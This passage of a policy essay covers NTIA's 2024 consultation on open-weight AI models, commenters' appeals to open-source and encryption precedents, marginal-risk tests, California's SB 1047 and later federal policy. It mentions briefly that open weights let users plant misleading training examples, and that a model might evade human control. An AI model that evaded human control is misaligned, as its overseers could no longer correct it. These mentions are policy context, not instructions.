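The 2024 analysis and the Hugging Face investigation are in some tension when both are cited in favour of open weights. The analysis found a low risk partly because it assumed that defenders would have better tools than attackers, but publishing a model's weights gives both sides the same tool. This helps a defender whose requests closed models have refused, but any advantage over attackers has to come from elsewhere, such as early access to a stronger closed model or the defender's knowledge of its own systems.

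Hugging Face also had the engineers and computers to run a large model at short notice. One reader of its disclosure asked whether a smaller organisation could do the same with a smaller model or would be helpless without expensive hardware. Another replied that four small AI computers could run GLM-5.2. Even with that hardware, a clinic with no security staff would need someone who knew what to ask the model.

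## How the appeals fared in government consultations

In February 2024, NTIA asked the public what the government should do about open-weight models. Supporters of openness cited the record of open-source software, the failure of encryption controls and court rulings on code. In July, NTIA advised against restricting weights for the time being, which was close to what most of these supporters wanted. But it based that advice mainly on a lack of evidence and made little use of the precedents they cited.

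### The questions and the answers

The consultation President Biden had ordered covered "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that were good at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or could easily be modified to be. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

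NTIA published its request on February 26, and many of the responses are dated March 27. NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the number as 362 without explaining the difference.

The Open Source Initiative's page summarises 31 comments, nearly all favourable to openness. It omits those from OpenAI and from the groups that wanted the government to prepare restrictions. The Initiative had also signed a joint letter, drafted by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, stressing the benefits of openness for research and asking officials to focus on marginal risk.

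Even in this favourable selection, most of the summaries are about competition, cost and innovation, and only the one for the Center for Data Innovation mentions encryption. Each summary is a single paragraph, so the full comments may have said more about software, but software's security record doesn't seem to have been the main argument for most of these organisations.

### What commenters took from software

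In one of the broadest appeals, the Abundance Institute told NTIA that the idea that open models are inherently riskier contradicts "decades of experience with open source software". The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said open models could offer better security and pointed out that most Americans already use systems built on open-source software. That widespread use is also why Heartbleed and Log4Shell were so serious.

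The research organisation RAND came closest to Raymond's wording. In a passage that NTIA quotes, RAND wrote that "a wider set of eyes" would be more likely to find problems the developers had overlooked, as happens with open-source software. But RAND didn't think this required developers to publish weights. It suggested they could instead let researchers and businesses use a model through a controlled service, which would provide many of the same benefits with less risk.

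Hugging Face (2024) argued that the risks of open-weight models are usually "broadly similar to any other part of a software system" and depend on how people use them. This is a fair description of a model that a bank uses for customer service, but a less fair one of a copy that a fraudster uses. Hugging Face also said that publishing the training data along with the weights helps people find flaws, and that poor documentation makes flaws harder to find.

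Mozilla warned that companies had long profited from open-source software without reinvesting in the communities that wrote it, a point that supporters of openness often leave out. OpenSSL had that problem before Heartbleed. Mozilla still favoured openness, but it accepted that openness alone would not produce a competitive market.

Few of these comments drew on coordinated disclosure. Intel came close when it asked for standards for identifying, addressing and reporting flaws, and it expected openness to help the community find and repair them faster. It's easier to see how this would work for people who want the repaired version than for people who don't.

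On free speech, the Abundance Institute compared weights to object code, since both communicate information to a computer. The comparison was odd because the judges in *Bernstein* had said their ruling did not cover object code. Mozilla was more cautious and wrote in a footnote that an argument similar to the one courts had accepted for source code could be made for weights.

The critics mostly relied on examples from AI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) described Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences. Less than a month after its release, somebody had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final" once the weights are public. The example shows how easily people can extend a model, but it doesn't show actual harm, because these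 viruses are common tools in gene therapy and aren't known to cause disease. It still weakens the hope that filtering the training data will keep an ability out of a published model.

OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to stop several state-backed hacking groups from using its models. It said it could not have stopped them if it had published the weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

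The table compares ten responses, including one from CISA, selected from more than 300. It doesn't show how common each view was.

| Who | Precedent | What it was said to show | What was conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | Open-source software; object code | Open models aren't inherently riskier, and publishing weights is speech | AI carries risks, though openness isn't their main cause |
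| Center for Data Innovation | Encryption controls | Restrictions would fail and would hurt American companies | Particular dangerous uses may need rules |
| Mozilla | Open-source software; rulings on source code | Openness helps competition, and weights may deserve protection as speech | Companies often take from open projects without giving back |
| Hugging Face | Software systems in general | Most risks are familiar and depend on use | Poor documentation limits scrutiny |
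| RAND | Open-source software | More people looking means more problems found | Controlled access offers many of the same benefits |
| Intel | Reporting and repairing flaws | Openness speeds up discovery and repair | Developers need security standards and must take responsibility |
| Withers, CNAS | Open-source software | Open weights bring some of the same benefits | There are important distinctions |
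| CISA | Open-source software security | Developers can make open models safer for the people who deploy them | Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | The importance of open software | Export controls weren't yet justified | The government should prepare them |
| OpenAI | None from software; its own action against hackers | A closed developer can cut off users who do harm | Experts disagree about how likely catastrophic risks are |

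The concessions show that the two sides disagreed less about software than their conclusions suggest. RAND accepted the argument that openness allows scrutiny but did not conclude that developers had to publish weights. Johns Hopkins cited the value of open software as a reason not to impose export controls immediately, but warned that biological risks might later justify them.

### CISA's mixed response

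CISA's response, dated May 2024, probably carried unusual weight because the agency helps defend public networks, knew open-source software well and did not sell AI models. In a later post about the response, CISA wrote that open-source software had faced similar debates in the 1990s and that developers of all AI models could learn from that history. It saw "significant value" in open models for cybersecurity, competition and innovation. The Stack contrasted the post with calls to leave AI development to large technology companies.

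CISA also said that weights released without training data give users limited means of verifying a model. A power company could test such a model, for example, but couldn't check whether somebody had planted misleading examples in the data. CISA supported the comparison with software but pointed out that most open-weight releases are harder to inspect than open source software because they omit the training data.

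CISA wrote, in a passage NTIA quotes in its endnotes, that "responsibly developed" open models were likely to be less prone to harm and misuse, on the whole, than models that nobody outside could audit. This goes further than the rest of its argument. An audit could help a developer remove a hidden flaw that threatens a user such as a power company, but CISA itself expected malicious users to get around many protections. The claim also depends on the word "responsibly", since a carefully developed open model may be safer than a careless closed one because of the care rather than the openness.

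### NTIA's three tests for marginal risk

In its report, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, and greater for large open-weight models than for smaller models or other technology, such as search engines. It also had to come from future open-weight models and exceed the risk from those already released.

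Suppose a company plans to release an open-weight model that can find flaws in factory control systems. If closed models offer criminals the same help, the risk fails the first condition. If closed models refuse but a free hacking tool works as well, it fails the second. If an open-weight model from last year can already find the same flaws, it fails the third. NTIA would have a reason to treat the new release differently only if the risk met all three conditions.

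The third condition makes sense for lawmakers, because a law can't remove copies people already have. But it moves the baseline with every release, so many small increases in risk can add up without any one of them looking serious. NTIA seems to have seen a related danger, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to publish another.

Commenters supported the idea of marginal risk much more than any of the software precedents. NTIA's endnotes quote 17 comments in favour of it, from organisations as different as Meta, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center. The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, wanted officials to replace vague talk of danger with precise study of how much danger open models add.

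The respondents agreed on the method but reached different conclusions. The software company Databricks thought the benefits of open models substantially outweighed the marginal risks, even for the most capable ones. GitHub (2024), the code-sharing site, said the available evidence didn't justify government restrictions. Johns Hopkins pointed out that nobody had yet published a study of how much biological design tools like Evo would add to someone's ability to design a weapon, and saw this partly as a sign that researchers hadn't run the right tests.

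### Where the precedents appear in the report

NTIA accepted a modest version of the argument from scrutiny. It wrote that open weights let more people look for vulnerabilities and "implement safety measures and patches", and it quoted RAND's sentence about eyes in an endnote. But it said that weights alone aren't enough for exhaustive testing, though most useful testing requires them. Unlike Zuckerberg that same month, it didn't claim that open models are safer than closed ones.

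NTIA saw the history of hacking tools as a reason to doubt that open-weight models would change much. It observed that tools such as Metasploit had for years been getting easier for people with few resources to obtain, so models might continue an existing trend. It also thought hackers might not bother to rebuild their methods around a model. Still, NTIA called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear.

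NTIA drew on the precedent of open-source software most when it discussed economics. It cited research finding that shared code had added trillions of dollars to the world economy, and quoted staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, who expected similar value from open weights. But it also cited claims that open-source software had increased global inequality, and that large companies had used it to set standards and benefit from unpaid work.

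The main text of NTIA's report does not discuss encryption. NTIA still argued that restrictions would do little if other countries didn't adopt them, and that investment and talent might move abroad. The Center for Data Innovation had drawn both arguments from the crypto wars, but anyone could make them without that precedent by looking at which countries were training models. NTIA also accepted that open weights could undermine American controls on chip exports by giving foreign developers a model they would otherwise have to train.

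NTIA attributed the First Amendment argument to "some commenters" and cited Rozenshtein against it in an endnote. In another note, it suggested that a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expression, but it left the question to the courts.

NTIA also acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. It added that an ability may be impossible to remove entirely from circulation once it appears in an open-weight model.

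NTIA also wrote about degrees of openness, as many commenters had asked. SIIA, a software trade association, described weights in its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) as one component that developers can share to varying degrees. This description weakens the comparison between open-source software and a release of weights alone.

NTIA was also sceptical of some evidence from closed developers. It replied to OpenAI's account of the hacking groups by noting that the hackers had been using closed models. They might therefore keep using them even when open ones were available. This counts against the assumption that serious attackers would all choose open models, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's point that a developer can cut off users of a closed model.

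### Why NTIA advised monitoring

NTIA considered whether to restrict weights, monitor models and prepare to act, or accept and perhaps promote openness. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. A ban would also make evidence harder to gather, because outside researchers could no longer study new models in the same way.

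NTIA warned that promoting openness without reservation might worsen many of the risks, which suggests that the history of software had not persuaded it that open models were safer. It also proposed keeping restrictions available for later, and even discussed requiring licences before release, so the crypto wars do not seem to have persuaded it that controls couldn't work.

NTIA's report could have reached the same recommendation with almost no mention of open-source software, because the recommendation depended on the evidence being inconclusive. The precedents may have had more influence on how NTIA responded to inconclusive evidence. It said that restrictions would impose substantial burdens and "should require significant evidence of risk", which in effect meant that people who wanted restrictions had to prove their case first.

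NTIA traced this preference to a long-standing American policy of supporting wide access to digital technology. Its endnotes cite the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for internet commerce, which encouraged industry to regulate itself. The example is awkward because the same administration was then restricting the export of strong encryption, a precedent that would have made the government look less relaxed about new technology.

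Critics could object that uncertainty should favour caution when a release can't be reversed. NTIA's own report supports this objection by saying that evidence of a danger might appear only after developers have built or released the model that causes it. NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability, officials would have some time to act before an open-weight model caught up, a period the report calls the "policymaking runway".

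Commenters disagreed about how long open models take to match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI said the gap had once been 28 months but had fallen to between eight and ten. Meta said nobody could estimate it in general. AISI later measured a gap of four to seven months for cyberattacks, which would leave a government little time to test a closed model, agree on a rule and enforce it.

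An appendix to the report shows how officials might decide. It asks who could make a weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to obtain, and lists possible responses for each combination:

- If it takes a specialised doctorate and the materials come only from heavily regulated suppliers, officials do nothing.
- If it takes a specialised master's degree and suppliers sell the materials without legal restrictions, officials consider restricting either the materials or certain models.
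- If an average person could do it despite heavy regulation of suppliers, officials consider restricting the models.

NTIA stressed that this was only an illustration, but it shows how the agency combined two positions that people in the debate often treat as opposites. Officials would sometimes act on materials rather than models, as the Center for Data Innovation preferred, and would restrict weights when controls on materials weren't enough.

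The plan required skills the government lacked, and NTIA admitted that officials could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. It recommended hiring experts, testing closed models and setting thresholds in advance. Without these steps, the plan would amount to leaving models alone until something went wrong.

The order's definition of a dual-use model also left out some of the clearest harm. NTIA found that open image models had increased the risk of sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, compared with both closed models and older technology. But the definition covered models with tens of billions of weights, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the open image models, had only 860 million. The software precedents also offered no remedy for the people in the images.

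### California's SB 1047

Supporters of open weights faced a more immediate threat in California. In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million and taking more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, including those caused by modified versions.

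The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, which she credited with innovations including GPS and the internet. The final bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so Meta would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers. The duty to guard against misuse of modified versions was a bigger problem for open weights, because the publisher of an open-weight model would have to prevent such misuse before release, while a closed developer can watch for it.

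The argument from open-source innovation didn't resolve that problem, but it showed what might be lost if developers decided that publishing was too risky. Like NTIA, legislators therefore had to weigh a known benefit of shared code against mostly future dangers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. NTIA had made a similar point about size two months earlier, noting that the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on several tests. The veto was a victory for supporters of open weights, but Newsom's stated reasons did not include the arguments that scrutiny makes models safe or that controls always fail.

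### Who stood to gain

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to distrust claims about the dangers of open models, especially from AI companies that wanted protection from competition. The warning was reasonable, since a company that sells access to a closed model loses customers when a rival gives away a similar one. But the firm also had an interest in the outcome, because it invests in start-ups, which save money by building on free models.

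The same is true of many companies that cited the public benefits of openness. Hugging Face and GitHub host open projects, and Meta gains when outside developers build tools for Llama. Microsoft had interests on both sides, since it had invested heavily in OpenAI but also offered Llama 2 to its cloud customers. When Reuters asked why it would support a competitor to OpenAI's models, Microsoft said giving developers a choice would strengthen its position as a cloud provider.

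These interests don't always predict what a company will say, and companies that sell closed models don't all support regulation that could hurt open ones. OpenAI, which sold closed models, opposed SB 1047 and argued that Congress should set the rules instead. Meta and Google also opposed the bill. Anthropic, another closed developer, wrote after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

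In July 2026 supporters renewed the appeal in an industry letter and through the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose name implies that security is a reason for openness. Companies that build on free models, host them, or sell the chips they run on have the most reason to join such a campaign. Their commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. A more useful test of such a campaign is whether its members pay people to find and fix flaws in models.

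### Federal policy after the consultation

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, shifted from monitoring open models to encouraging them. It left developers free to decide whether to publish weights but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It also directed NTIA to bring people together to help smaller businesses adopt them.

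The plan argued that open models help start-ups that don't want to depend on one supplier, organisations with data too sensitive to send to a closed developer, and researchers who need access to weights. It also said that American open models had strategic value because they could become a worldwide standard. It did not argue that open models were safer because more people could inspect them.

Software security did influence another part of the plan. To protect critical infrastructure, the plan called for federal agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with companies through existing channels for software flaws. This practical use of coordinated disclosure applies to closed models as well as open ones.

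By late 2026 the federal government appears to have adopted no general ban on publishing the weights of American models, and it had dropped even its unenforced export controls on closed models. Officials were more worried about who led the field. The restrictions discussed in August 2026 concerned Chinese open-weight models, which American companies and researchers were already using. Restricting those models would raise the old question of whether the government can keep people from getting software that is available for download abroad, though this time officials would be trying to keep the software out of the country.
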